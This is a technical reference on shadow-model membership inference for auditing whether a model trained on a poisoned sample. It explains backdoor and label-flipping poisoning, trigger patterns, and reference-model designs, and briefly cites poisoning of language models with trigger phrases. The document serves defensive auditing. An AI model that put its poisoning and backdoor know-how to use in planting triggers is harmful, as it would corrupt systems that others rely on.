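# Testing whether a trained model memorised a poisoned sample: shadow-model membership inference, how it is built and how it is validated

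## What does it mean for a model to have memorised a poisoned sample?

Membership inference means determining from a trained model whether a particular sample was in its training data. Most work on it concerns privacy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to attacks on genomic statistics and gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where learning that someone took part reveals something private about them. The technique began as a privacy threat, but *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes how it also led to tools for auditing models.

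This reference covers how to test whether a model memorised a sample that someone believes an attacker tampered with. An auditor may need this test after finding suspect files in a public dataset that a developer has already trained on. A data owner may want to know whether a developer used their records, including tampered copies. Engineers who have tried to remove poison from a model need to check whether they succeeded, and Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023) note in *Why Train More?* that auditors can use membership tests to verify deletions. In all these cases, the shadow-model approach is to train further models on known data and compare the suspect model with them.

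### Classifiers and poisoned data

Image classification is the simplest setting. A training set is a list of samples, each with an image and a label such as "dog". The trained classifier takes an image and returns a prediction vector with one probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a sample. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9. Because training lowers the loss on the training samples in particular, models usually do better on those than on new ones. A large gap is called overfitting. Good practice shrinks the gap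 without closing it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) used several techniques against overfitting when they trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier reached 92% accuracy on unseen images, 8 points below its accuracy on the training images.

A poisoned sample is a training sample that someone has deliberately altered or mislabelled to change what the model learns. The crudest method is label flipping, where the attacker changes the label but not the image. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can alter only the images. Some attackers want to ruin the model altogether, while others want to change its output on a few chosen inputs.

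In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same label. The model then learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears, and this learned response is the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the technique. In one of its examples, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign could serve as the trigger for a traffic-sign classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary test of the model would not have revealed the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack as successful if the trigger works on new inputs and performance on clean inputs stays about the same.

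The standard measure of whether the trigger works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the poisoner's chosen output. (The privacy literature uses the same phrase for something else. In Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks, it means the share of correct guesses about the training data. Here it always refers to the backdoor.)

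### The membership game

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and a tester. The version that Choi and colleagues use suits the poisoning case well:

1. The challenger draws a training set S.
2. The tester picks a sample z, made up of an input x and a label y, and hands it over.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin. One side means training on S together with z, the other means training on S alone.
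4. The tester receives the trained model and guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing is right half the time. Choi and colleagues measure how much better a tester does by its advantage, which is the probability that it guesses "in" when z was in minus the probability that it guesses "in" when z was out. The advantage is 0 for a tester with no information and 1 for a perfect tester.

What the result means depends on how the game chooses the sample. In the game that Carlini and colleagues define, a coin toss decides whether the tester sees a random member of the training set or a fresh draw from the same source. Salem and colleagues point out that using randomly drawn samples measures the average risk, while fixing a sample in advance measures the risk for that sample. An auditor with one suspect image needs the fixed-sample game, because a tester could do well on average but badly on that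 image, or the reverse. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) formalises this game as many rounds with the same sample and a new coin toss each time.

In a real audit, someone has already trained the model once, and no fair coin decided whether to include the sample. The prior (the probability, before any test, that the sample was in the data) might therefore be 50% or one in a million. The tester may have the model's weights, only its prediction vectors, or only the predicted label. Choi and colleagues also assume the tester knows all of S except the result of the coin toss. That is reasonable for engineers checking a deletion from their own data, but an outside auditor will rarely know so much.

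The tester must also decide what counts as the same sample. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) discusses a strict definition, which counts only exact matches as members, and a looser one, which also counts samples with nearly the same meaning. It found that an attacker who poisons the training set can make existing tests perform well below random guessing, even under the looser definition. An exact match for a poisoned image must have the same label and trigger. The original photograph with its correct label is a different sample, so evidence that the model trained on the original would not show that it trained on the poisoned copy.

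### Membership, memorisation and attack success

Three questions about a poisoned sample are easy to run together:

- **Membership:** was the sample in the training data?
- **Memorisation:** did its presence change the model's output on that sample?
- **Attack success:** does the poison do what the poisoner wanted?

A poisoned sample is a member if the model was trained on it, and nothing that happens later can change that. Memorisation is the effect the sample had on the model, defined by comparing the model trained with the sample to the model trained without it. An attack succeeds if the model now behaves as the attacker intended, usually on inputs that were never in the training set.

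The standard definition of memorisation comes from work on why models fit odd examples at all. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) introduced it, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put it to experimental use. For a sample z with input x and label y:

mem(z) = Pr[a model trained **with** z outputs y on x] − Pr[a model trained **without** z outputs y on x]

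The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights, so they describe a training procedure and a dataset. A single trained model is therefore not enough to estimate mem(z), which requires several models trained with the sample and several trained without it. Feldman and Zhang estimate that reaching a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred training runs without the sample. Repeating that for each of 50,000 samples would take millions of runs, so they trained a few thousand models on random 70% subsets of the data and used each one as a "with" model for most samples and a "without" model for the rest. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the idea to text by replacing the probability of the right label with the share of words or word fragments that the model predicts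 correctly. They introduced the name "counterfactual memorisation"; other authors call the same quantity self-influence.

Memorisation in this sense differs from overfitting, because a model that generalises well may still have memorised one mislabelled photograph. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) stress in their survey *SoK* that the gap between training and test performance is an average, so it cannot be used to identify individual memorised samples.

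In a first invented example, a poisoner labels a single picture of a horse "dog", with no trigger. Models trained with the picture call it a dog with probability 0.95, and models trained without it do so with probability 0.02. Memorisation is the difference, 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Feldman and Zhang observe that memorising is the only way to fit a label that cannot be predicted from the rest of the data.

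If the tester guesses "in" whenever the model answers "dog", the tester's advantage in the membership game equals the memorisation score by definition. The tester makes that guess 95% of the time when the picture was in and 2% of the time when it was out, so the advantage is 0.93. Other rules may do better, so the best tester's advantage is at least the memorisation score. Choi and colleagues derive a formal lower bound of this sort.

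Suppose that 500 images carry the same small red square and the label "dog", and that the resulting backdoor has an attack success rate of 99%. If we remove one of these images and retrain the model, it still learns to associate the square with "dog" from the other 499, so it assigns "dog" a probability of about 0.99 on the removed image. Since no probability exceeds 1, including the image in training could raise this by at most about 0.01. Memorisation of the image is therefore close to zero, even though the image was in the original training data and the attack almost always succeeds. In general, the better a backdoor works without a given sample, the less the model can memorise that sample.

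Khaddaj and colleagues define g(k) as the model's average output on triggered examples outside its training set when exactly k triggered examples were in it. An attack with 500 triggered examples changes this output by g(500) − g(0), which must be large for the backdoor to work. Adding one triggered example to k others changes it by g(k + 1) − g(k), which can be tiny once k is large. To estimate such curves, they added a red square to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, about 500, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the resulting dataset. Because the poison's effect comes from the group, the defence in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) searches for sets of training samples that influence one another unusually strongly.

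Measurements on ordinary text show a similar split. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model on questions and answers, giving each record a 50% chance of being included in each copy's training data. Some records were unique, while others came in groups of five near-identical versions. Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on it by 1.410 on average, compared with 0.495 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers to the near-duplicated records far more closely (0.363 against 0.070 on a standard scale of textual overlap). These records were harmless and the groups small, so the numbers do not carry over to a set of 500 poisoned images, but I expect the direction of the difference to. Attackers do submit families of similar samples. NIST describes an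 incident in which someone caused the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar but not identical samples of it.

A low score can also mean that the model never learned the sample. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest texts in their data scored low because even the models trained on them could not predict them. A model can likewise fail to learn from poison in its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents meant to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked in every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 100, they saw no successful attack. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that switched the model's language from English to German,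 further training on clean data slowly lowered the attack success rate, even though the models had been trained on the poison.

A trigger can work even if nobody poisoned the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on unmodified ImageNet predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that any particular sample was in the training data. A high memorisation score is also no sign that someone poisoned the sample. Feldman and Zhang estimated a score of 0.3 or more for about 32% of ImageNet's training examples, and the high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled and unusual pictures.

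Which measure matters depends on the purpose of the test. A data owner complaining of unauthorised use needs to establish membership. Engineers checking a clean-up care most about attack success, because a model that still responds to the trigger is dangerous regardless of what happened to any one sample. An auditor with a suspect file often wants to know about membership, label memorisation and attack success, but a membership test addresses only the first, using traces the sample left in the model's outputs. Those traces can be too small to register as label memorisation. If including a sample raises the probability of its label from 0.990 to 0.996, the model's answer stays the same and label memorisation is zero, but a tester who sees the full prediction vector can use the change as evidence. *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples* (Xu and Tan, 2025)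 presents a test for samples that leave such faint traces.

### Measuring a tester's errors

Most tests produce a score and declare a sample a member when the score passes a threshold. Four measures describe how well this works:

- The **true-positive rate** is the share of members that the test flags as members.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.
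- **Precision** is the share of flagged samples that really are members. Unlike the two rates, it depends on how common members were among the samples tested.
- **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A membership test's average accuracy can overstate how well it identifies members. Carlini and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 classifier to examine the simplest test, which flags a sample as a member when the model's loss on it is low. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. Easy images get a low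 loss whether or not the model trained on them. The 1% of samples with the highest loss were all non-members, so the test could rule out membership for some samples but could not confirm it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. An auditor about to accuse a supplier of passing on poisoned data has good reason to follow them, because a false positive could lead to a wrongful accusation. For engineers checking a clean-up, a missed sample is worse than a false alarm, since it may leave the poison in the deployed model, while a false alarm only leads to some unnecessary retraining.

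## How are the shadow models and the attack classifier built?

An auditor who queries the target model on a suspect sample gets a prediction vector, but that vector alone does not reveal membership. A probability of 0.93 for the sample's label could mean that the model trained on the sample or just that the sample is easy to classify. To tell which, the auditor needs examples of a similar model's predictions on members and non-members. The target cannot provide these because its training data are unknown. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) solved this by training their own "shadow models" on data they had chosen, so they knew which samples each model had trained on.

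### The procedure

1. Collect data in the same format as the target's training data and from a similar source. Shokri and colleagues kept this data separate from the target's training set, which is the hardest case for the tester.
2. For each shadow model, draw a training half and a held-out half of the same size, with no samples in common. The data for different shadow models may overlap.
3. Train each shadow model on its training half in the way the developer trained the target. If the developer used a commercial training service, the tester can use the same service without knowing how it works.
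4. Query each shadow model on both of its halves and keep the prediction vectors.
5. Label the vectors from the training half "in" and those from the held-out half "out".
6. Sort the vectors by the label of the sample that produced them, and train one attack classifier for each class.
7. Query the target on the suspect sample and pass the result to the attack classifier for that sample's label.

In pseudocode, with k shadow models and n samples in each half:

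```
for i = 1 to k:
    train_set, held_out = two disjoint random draws of n samples
    shadow = train(train_set)              # same recipe as the target
    for (x, y) in train_set: add (shadow(x), "in")  to table[y]
    for (x, y) in held_out:  add (shadow(x), "out") to table[y]

for each class y:
    attack[y] = train_classifier(table[y])

answer = attack[y_suspect](target(x_suspect))
```

Each class has its own attack classifier because the typical prediction vector depends heavily on the class. Shokri and colleagues mostly used small neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units for these classifiers. For a mislabelled poisoned sample, the relevant classifier is the one for the poisoner's label, since the target model would have learned that label.

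Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and two shadow models return these invented vectors for photos labelled "dog":

| Shadow model | Photo | Cat | Dog | Horse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | in |
| 1 | B | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | in |
| 1 | C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | out |
| 2 | C | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | in |
| 2 | A | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | out |
| 2 | D | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | out |

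The attack classifier might learn from these rows to output "in" whenever the probability of "dog" is above 0.9. This rule catches all three members but also flags photo D, an easy picture that the second shadow model never trained on, so its precision is 3 out of 4. If the target returns (0.02, 0.93, 0.05) for a suspect sample labelled "dog", the rule outputs "in". A real attack classifier learns from thousands of rows and can use the whole vector.

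### Where the shadow data come from

The best shadow data are real samples from the same source as the target model's training data. For testers who have no such samples, Shokri and colleagues proposed three substitutes.

The first way to get shadow data is to synthesise it by querying the target. The tester picks a class, starts from a random record, and repeatedly changes some of its features at random, keeping each change if the target's probability for that class does not fall. Once that class has the highest probability and the probability passes a minimum, the record becomes a candidate for the shadow data. This method assumes that records the target classifies confidently resemble its training records, and that the tester can send many queries (about 156 per record in the experiments). Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail for high-resolution images, where there are too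 many possible inputs to explore.

The second substitute needs only population statistics. If the tester knows how common each value of each feature is, they can build artificial records by drawing each feature's value independently. These records lose any relationship between features, such as the fact that shoppers usually buy two products together.

The third is a noisy version of real data, which assumes the tester has data similar to the target model's training data. Shokri and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10% or 20% of the features in real records with random values.

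They compared the first two substitutes with real data on a model of shopping habits. Precision was 0.935 with real data, 0.896 with records synthesised from the target and 0.795 with records built from statistics. With the synthesised records, however, the attack found only 53% of members, compared with 99% for the other two. It also did very badly on a few rare classes, because the search could not find representative records for them. They tested noisy data on a model of people's movements around Bangkok, where precision fell from 0.678 to 0.666 with 10% noise and to 0.613 with 20%. An auditor of an image classifier will usually need real images, since neither querying nor simple statistics will produce realistic ones.

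### The original results

Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for each of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20 for the shopping data. They always tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5. On shopping data with 100 classes, the attack's median precision across classes was 0.94 against a model from Google's training service and 0.74 against one from Amazon's service with default settings.

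The attack flagged nearly all members in both cases. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 0.94 therefore means it also flagged about 6 of every 100 non-members, and a precision of 0.74 means about 35. The second error rate is too high for an auditor to base an accusation on the test.

On CIFAR-10, the attack's median precision was between 0.71 and 0.78, depending on the size of the training set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, it was at least 0.97. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.517 overall, barely better than guessing.

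Most of these differences follow the gap between the target's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. The table lists results for the nine models that Shokri and colleagues trained with Google's service, ordered by this gap. "Adult" is a set of census records, and the number after "Purchases" is the number of classes.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Attack precision |
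|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.6 | 0.503 |
| Purchases, 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 1.5 | 0.505 |
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.928 | 5.6 | 0.517 |
| Purchases, 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 13.3 | 0.550 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 15.1 | 0.657 |
| Purchases, 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 21.9 | 0.590 |
| Purchases, 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 30.7 | 0.860 |
| Locations | 1.000 | 0.673 | 32.7 | 0.678 |
| Purchases, 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 34.0 | 0.935 |

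The gap matters because a tester can exploit it by calling a sample a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. This rule is right about members as often as the model is right on its training data, and wrong about non-members as often as the model is right on new data. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021) shows that the rule's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members is therefore (1 + g)/2, where g is the gap written as a fraction. A gap of 34 points gives 67% accuracy without any shadow models. The shadow-model attack can do better because it also uses the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on members even when the model classifies both groups correctly.

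The number of classes also affects the attack. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the second tells the attack classifier nothing new. More classes give it more information, and Shokri and colleagues suggest that a model also has to remember more about its training data to tell more classes apart.

The gap between training and test accuracy does not fully explain how well the attack works. On the 100-class shopping data, Amazon's default model had a larger gap than Google's (47 points against 34), but the attack on it was much less precise. Shokri and colleagues conclude that the type and structure of the model also matter. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes models built to reveal membership with almost no gap. The training program used secret keys to add three extra images for each real one, each with a pseudo-random label.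 A tester with the keys could recreate the extra images and check whether the model gave the expected labels. On MNIST, this gave a membership advantage of at least 0.9 for all but the smallest networks, although the gap was under 2 points for most of them.

Still, the early results look less impressive for ordinary samples in well-trained models. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that a meaningful test must work on models with a gap of at most 10 points, which they describe as a permissive limit. Only three of the nine Google-trained models meet it, and the attack's precision on those three never exceeded 0.517. The CIFAR models were worse, correctly classifying only 60% of new CIFAR-10 images and 20% of new CIFAR-100 images with the largest training sets.

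### Simpler versions

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simpler setup would suffice. They trained one shadow model and one attack classifier for all classes together, and gave the classifier only the three highest probabilities in each vector, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, this attack had a precision of 0.95 and found 95% of members. Their rerun of the original method with 10 shadow models had the same precision and found 94%. Adding more shadow models to the simpler attack, up to 10, made no significant difference. But their CIFAR-100 target had a gap of 78 points between training and test accuracy, so almost any reasonable test would have worked on it.

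*Salem paper attacks*, a tutorial notebook, runs this version on artificial data with two classes. The target model classified all 250 of its training samples correctly but only 45% of 250 others, below the 50% expected from guessing. The attack classifier flagged 231 of the members and 47 of the non-members, a false-positive rate of 19% even against a model that had learned nothing beyond its training data.

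Sorting the probabilities also removes the record of which class each one belongs to, and this matters for poisoned samples. If a target model gives a horse picture a probability of 0.95 for one class and little for the others, the sorted vector looks the same whether that class is "horse" or "dog". An auditor testing whether the model memorised a horse mislabelled "dog" needs to keep the label.

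Yeom and colleagues removed the attack classifier as well. They used the loss test from the previous section, with the average loss on the training data as the threshold. The test takes a single query. Its precision was 0.694 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for Shokri and colleagues, and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, compared with more than 0.99. On MNIST, both methods were close to 0.5. Developers sometimes publish the average training loss. When they don't, as Li and colleagues point out, the natural way to estimate it is to train a shadow model, so the test can require far more computation than the single query.

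Li and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions, using 50 shadow models where a method needed them. The table shows each method's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. The CIFAR figures are averages over five network designs.

| Data | Gap (points) | Correct label means "in" | One attack classifier per class | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.8 | 61.2% | 63.8% | 65.6% |
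| CIFAR-100 | 61.8 | 80.8% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Texas hospital stays | 28.0 | 64.3% | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| Purchases, 100 | 19.0 | 60.1% | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The loss threshold matched or beat the attack classifiers on every dataset, even though the classifiers had access to the full prediction vector. Li and colleagues conclude that the probability of the correct label is the most useful feature and that the rest of the vector adds little. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) draws on the history of the method to argue similarly that a test works because of the statistical difference between predictions on members and non-members, rather than because of a more complex attack classifier.

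An attack classifier can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) re-examined two defences that had seemed to reduce membership inference to guessing, because neural attack classifiers were only 50.1% to 51.6% accurate against them. Song and Mittal attacked the same defended models with simple thresholds, set separately for each class using shadow models, and reached 58.6% to 74.2% accuracy. They suggest that poor settings, such as the wrong learning rate or number of hidden layers, can weaken a neural attack classifier. An auditor who gets a negative result from one should therefore try thresholds before concluding that the model did not memorise the sample.

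Thresholds still misclassify easy samples, so later methods compare each sample with itself across many shadow models, which has pushed the number of shadow models back up. In its experiments, *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) used 10 shadow models for two existing attacks and 128 or 256 for eight others, including the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA).

### What the method assumes

The basic recipe rests on four assumptions:

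- The tester has data similar to the target's training data.
- The shadow models have a similar architecture to the target, and the tester trains them in a similar way.
- The target returns confidence values, and not only a label.
- The suspect sample behaves like the ordinary samples that the attack classifier learned from.

The evidence is mixed on whether shadow models need **data similar to the target's**. Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with a precision of 0.94. The attack transferred because the three highest probabilities separated members from non-members in a similar way on both datasets. It failed between other pairs of datasets that lacked this similarity. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) tested a milder mismatch, with shadow models trained on CIFAR-10 images and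 a target trained on ImageNet images. All the existing attacks did significantly worse than when the two sources matched. The newsgroup result probably owes a lot to the target's very large gap between training and test accuracy, so an auditor can't count on repeating it.

Small differences in architecture and training between the shadow model and its target seem to do limited harm. On the shopping data, Salem and colleagues measured a precision of 0.89 with a matching shadow model, 0.86 when they halved its batch size, hidden units and regularisation, and 0.82 when they doubled them. Using a different kind of algorithm, such as a random forest to imitate a neural network, gave poor results. They got around this by training several kinds of model on the same data and pooling the outputs.

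Differences between the shadow models and the target can also add up. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested models that classify points in a network, and every attack became weaker when the shadow models' architecture, optimiser and share of the data were changed together. If only the training settings are unknown, the tester may be able to find suitable ones. In *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues chose settings that made the distribution of the shadow models' outputs match the target's. For models adapted from an existing one, this worked almost as well as knowing the real settings.

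Building shadow models is easier for engineers testing their own clean-up, because they know how they trained the model. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives another reason for these engineers to use the same architecture: any change in the test's result then reflects the unlearning method rather than a structural difference between the models.

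Shokri and colleagues tested how accurate their attack remained when the target model revealed less about its confidence. On a shopping model with 100 classes, the attack was right 92% of the time, whether given the full vector of probabilities or only the top three. Accuracy fell to 89% with only the top probability and to 66% with only the predicted label. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place offered little protection, since the attack was still right 89% of the time.

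A poisoned sample is most likely to break the last assumption. Suppose the target model gives "dog" a probability of 0.70 for the horse mislabelled "dog". The rule from the worked example outputs "out", because 0.70 is low for a dog photo. But in the previous section's example, models trained without the picture gave "dog" a probability of only 0.02, so 0.70 is strong evidence that this model trained on it. The attack classifier misses this because it learned from ordinary dog photos. An auditor needs shadow models trained with this particular sample, others trained without it, and a test such as LiRA that compares how the two groups respond to it.

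*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) points out that a tester cannot tune the threshold using the target's scores on its own training data, because that would require already knowing which samples are members. The threshold has to come from the shadow models, so errors in how they imitate the target carry over into the result.

### The recipe on translation models

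Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, applied the method to machine translation, where the output is a sentence instead of a vector of class probabilities. They trained the target model on about 10 million German-English sentence pairs and ten shadow models on part of the same data. Each shadow model then translated sentences from inside and outside its training set. The attack classifiers took as input measures of how closely each translation matched the reference translation, namely the number of shared word sequences and BLEU, a standard score of overlap.

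For single sentences, the attack failed. Five kinds of attack classifier were right between 49.9% and 50.4% of the time. They did little better on held-out shadow models, reaching at most 51.1%, so the main problem was that the features contained almost no information about membership, rather than a mismatch between the shadow models and the target. Adding the translation model's own score for its output did not help, but that score is a single number and much less informative than a full prediction vector.

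The attack's higher accuracy on text from unfamiliar sources is misleading. For example, one attack classifier correctly labelled 94% of the sentences from a translation of the Koran, but none of these sentences were in the training data, so the figure only measures how often the classifier labelled a sentence "out". Another attack classifier scored 100% by labelling every sentence "out".

For groups of 500 sentences, either all in the training data or all outside it, accuracy on held-out shadow models rose to between 62.5% and 70%. On the real target it stayed between 50% and 52%, because the target translated better than the shadow models (BLEU 42.6 compared with 38.6). The attack classifiers associated better translations with membership, so they labelled almost every group "in". After Hisamoto and colleagues corrected for the difference in average quality, two of the five classifiers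 reached 59% and 61%, while the others stayed close to 50%. A tester can make the same correction by running the target and the shadow models on sentences that none of them trained on and comparing their scores.

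## How must the reference models change when the sample is poisoned?

A shadow-model test compares the target with two groups of models, an "in" group trained with the data being tested and an "out" group trained without it. A positive result means that the target looks more like the "in" group. The conclusion an auditor can draw depends on whether the "out" group lacked one poisoned sample or all of them.

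*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) showed that a participant in federated learning, where many parties train a model together, can run such a test on its own poisoned samples.

Take the earlier example of 500 images that carry a small red square and the label "dog". The suspect sample, z, is one of them, a photo of a horse. There are three ways to build the two groups:

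| Design | "In" models train on | "Out" models train on | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave one out | Clean data and the whole poison set | The same, without z | Whether the target trained on z |
| B: clean baseline | Clean data and the whole poison set | Clean data only | Whether the target absorbed the poison set as a group |
| C: random halves | Clean data and a random half of the poison set that includes z | Clean data and a random half that excludes z | Each poisoned sample in turn, with one pool of models |

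The next table gives invented figures for the probability of "dog" that shadow models return on z.

| Training data | Average probability of "dog" on z |
|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.020 |
| Clean data and the other 499 poisoned images | 0.990 |
| Clean data and all 500 poisoned images | 0.996 |

### Design A: leave out one sample

Here the auditor compares the last two rows. They differ by 0.006, which is the effect of including z in training when the other 499 images are also included.

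Li and colleagues describe an early version of this design by Long and colleagues. The tester draws k datasets and trains two shadow models for each, one with the suspect sample added and one without it. The tester then checks which group's prediction vectors on that sample lie closer to the target model's. If the sample is poisoned, all k datasets must also contain the rest of the poison set. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) likewise add the poisons they know about to every shadow model's training set, to keep the shadow models as similar to the target as possible.

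An auditor who holds only z may not know that the other 499 poisoned images exist. They would then train the "out" models on clean data only, and those models would give "dog" a probability of 0.02. If the target trained on the other 499 images but not on z, it would give "dog" a probability of 0.990, and the test would wrongly flag z as a member.

The auditor can guard against this by adding the red square to some new photos and querying the target with them. If the target classifies them all as dogs, it has probably trained on other images with the square, and both groups of shadow models need such images in their training data too. The auditor can make substitutes for these images by adding the same square and label to other photos. If the only poisoned sample is z, a mislabelled picture with no trigger, designs A and B are identical.

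Design A takes a lot of compute when there are many suspects, because each one needs its own "out" group. With 64 models per group, testing all 500 images would take 64 + 500 × 64 = 32,064 models.

### Design B: leave out the whole poison set

In Design B, the auditor compares the first and last rows of the table. The difference of 0.976 is easy to detect, but almost none of it comes from z. A target trained on the other 499 images but not on z would return 0.990, which is far closer to the "in" average of 0.996 than to the "out" average of 0.02, so the test would give a false positive for z.

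The other 499 images account for 0.970 of the 0.976, and z accounts for 0.006. Khaddaj and colleagues measured the same effect in real models. As a model trained on more poisoned images, its output on poisoned images it had not trained on moved steadily towards the poisoner's label, while its output on clean images did not change.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) uses this type of design, comparing models trained with and without k poisoned points, to test how private a training algorithm is. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or replacing one training sample changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a small ε means strong privacy. Replacing k samples can then change it by at most a factor of e^(kε). The paper measures how much likelier some outcome becomes with the poisoned points, then divides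 the logarithm of that ratio by k to get a lower bound on ε for the training algorithm. The design suits this purpose, but it does not measure the effect of any particular poisoned point. For an ordinary backdoor, the test uses the loss on triggered images from the test set, so it can succeed without querying any training sample.

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) planted 500 randomly mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, trained with added noise to protect privacy, and audited the images both individually and as a group. The individual audit gave a lower bound on ε of about 0.20, which corresponds to an outcome becoming 1.2 times as likely. The group audit gave a lower bound of 3.54, or about 34 times as likely. The individual audit used a single training run and the group audit used hundreds, so grouping may not account for the whole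 gap. Modi and colleagues warn that there is no formal way to convert the group figure into a figure for one sample.

Design B is still the right choice for auditors who care about the poison set as a group, such as engineers who want to know whether it affected their model, or a developer deciding whether to discard a supplier's entire delivery. It can also detect a large poison set whose samples each have an effect too small to measure. A positive result supports the statement "this model behaves as if it had trained on poison of this type", but the actual poison could have been another set with the same trigger.

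### Design C: random halves

For each shadow model, the auditor tosses a coin for every image in the poison set and includes the ones that come up heads. Any given image is then in about half of the models and out of the rest:

```
for each shadow model k:
    chosen[k] = each poisoned sample, kept with probability 1/2
    model[k]  = train(clean_data + chosen[k])

for each poisoned sample z with label y:
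    in_rate  = share of models with z in chosen[k] that answer y
    out_rate = share of models without z that answer y
    memorisation[z] = in_rate - out_rate
```

Feldman and Zhang used the same estimator of counterfactual memorisation, but they also sampled the clean data. This estimator replaces the 32,064 models of design A with a single pool of perhaps 128.

Each training set includes or leaves out the other poisoned images at random, so they are about equally common in the "in" and "out" groups for z, and their influence roughly cancels, but only over many training runs. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) treats memorisation as the causal effect of including a sample, and points out that tests based on one training run suffer from interference between samples included together.

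The drawback is that each shadow model trains on only about half of the poison. With 500 poisoned images, each model gets about 250, give or take 11. If the target trained on all 500, the backdoor in the shadow models may be weaker, and adding one image may affect them more than it affected the target. If the poison set is small, half of it may be too little to create a backdoor.

One way to avoid this is to double the pool. The auditor makes another 500 images in the same way and, for each model, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of the 1,000 images, so that each model trains on about 500.

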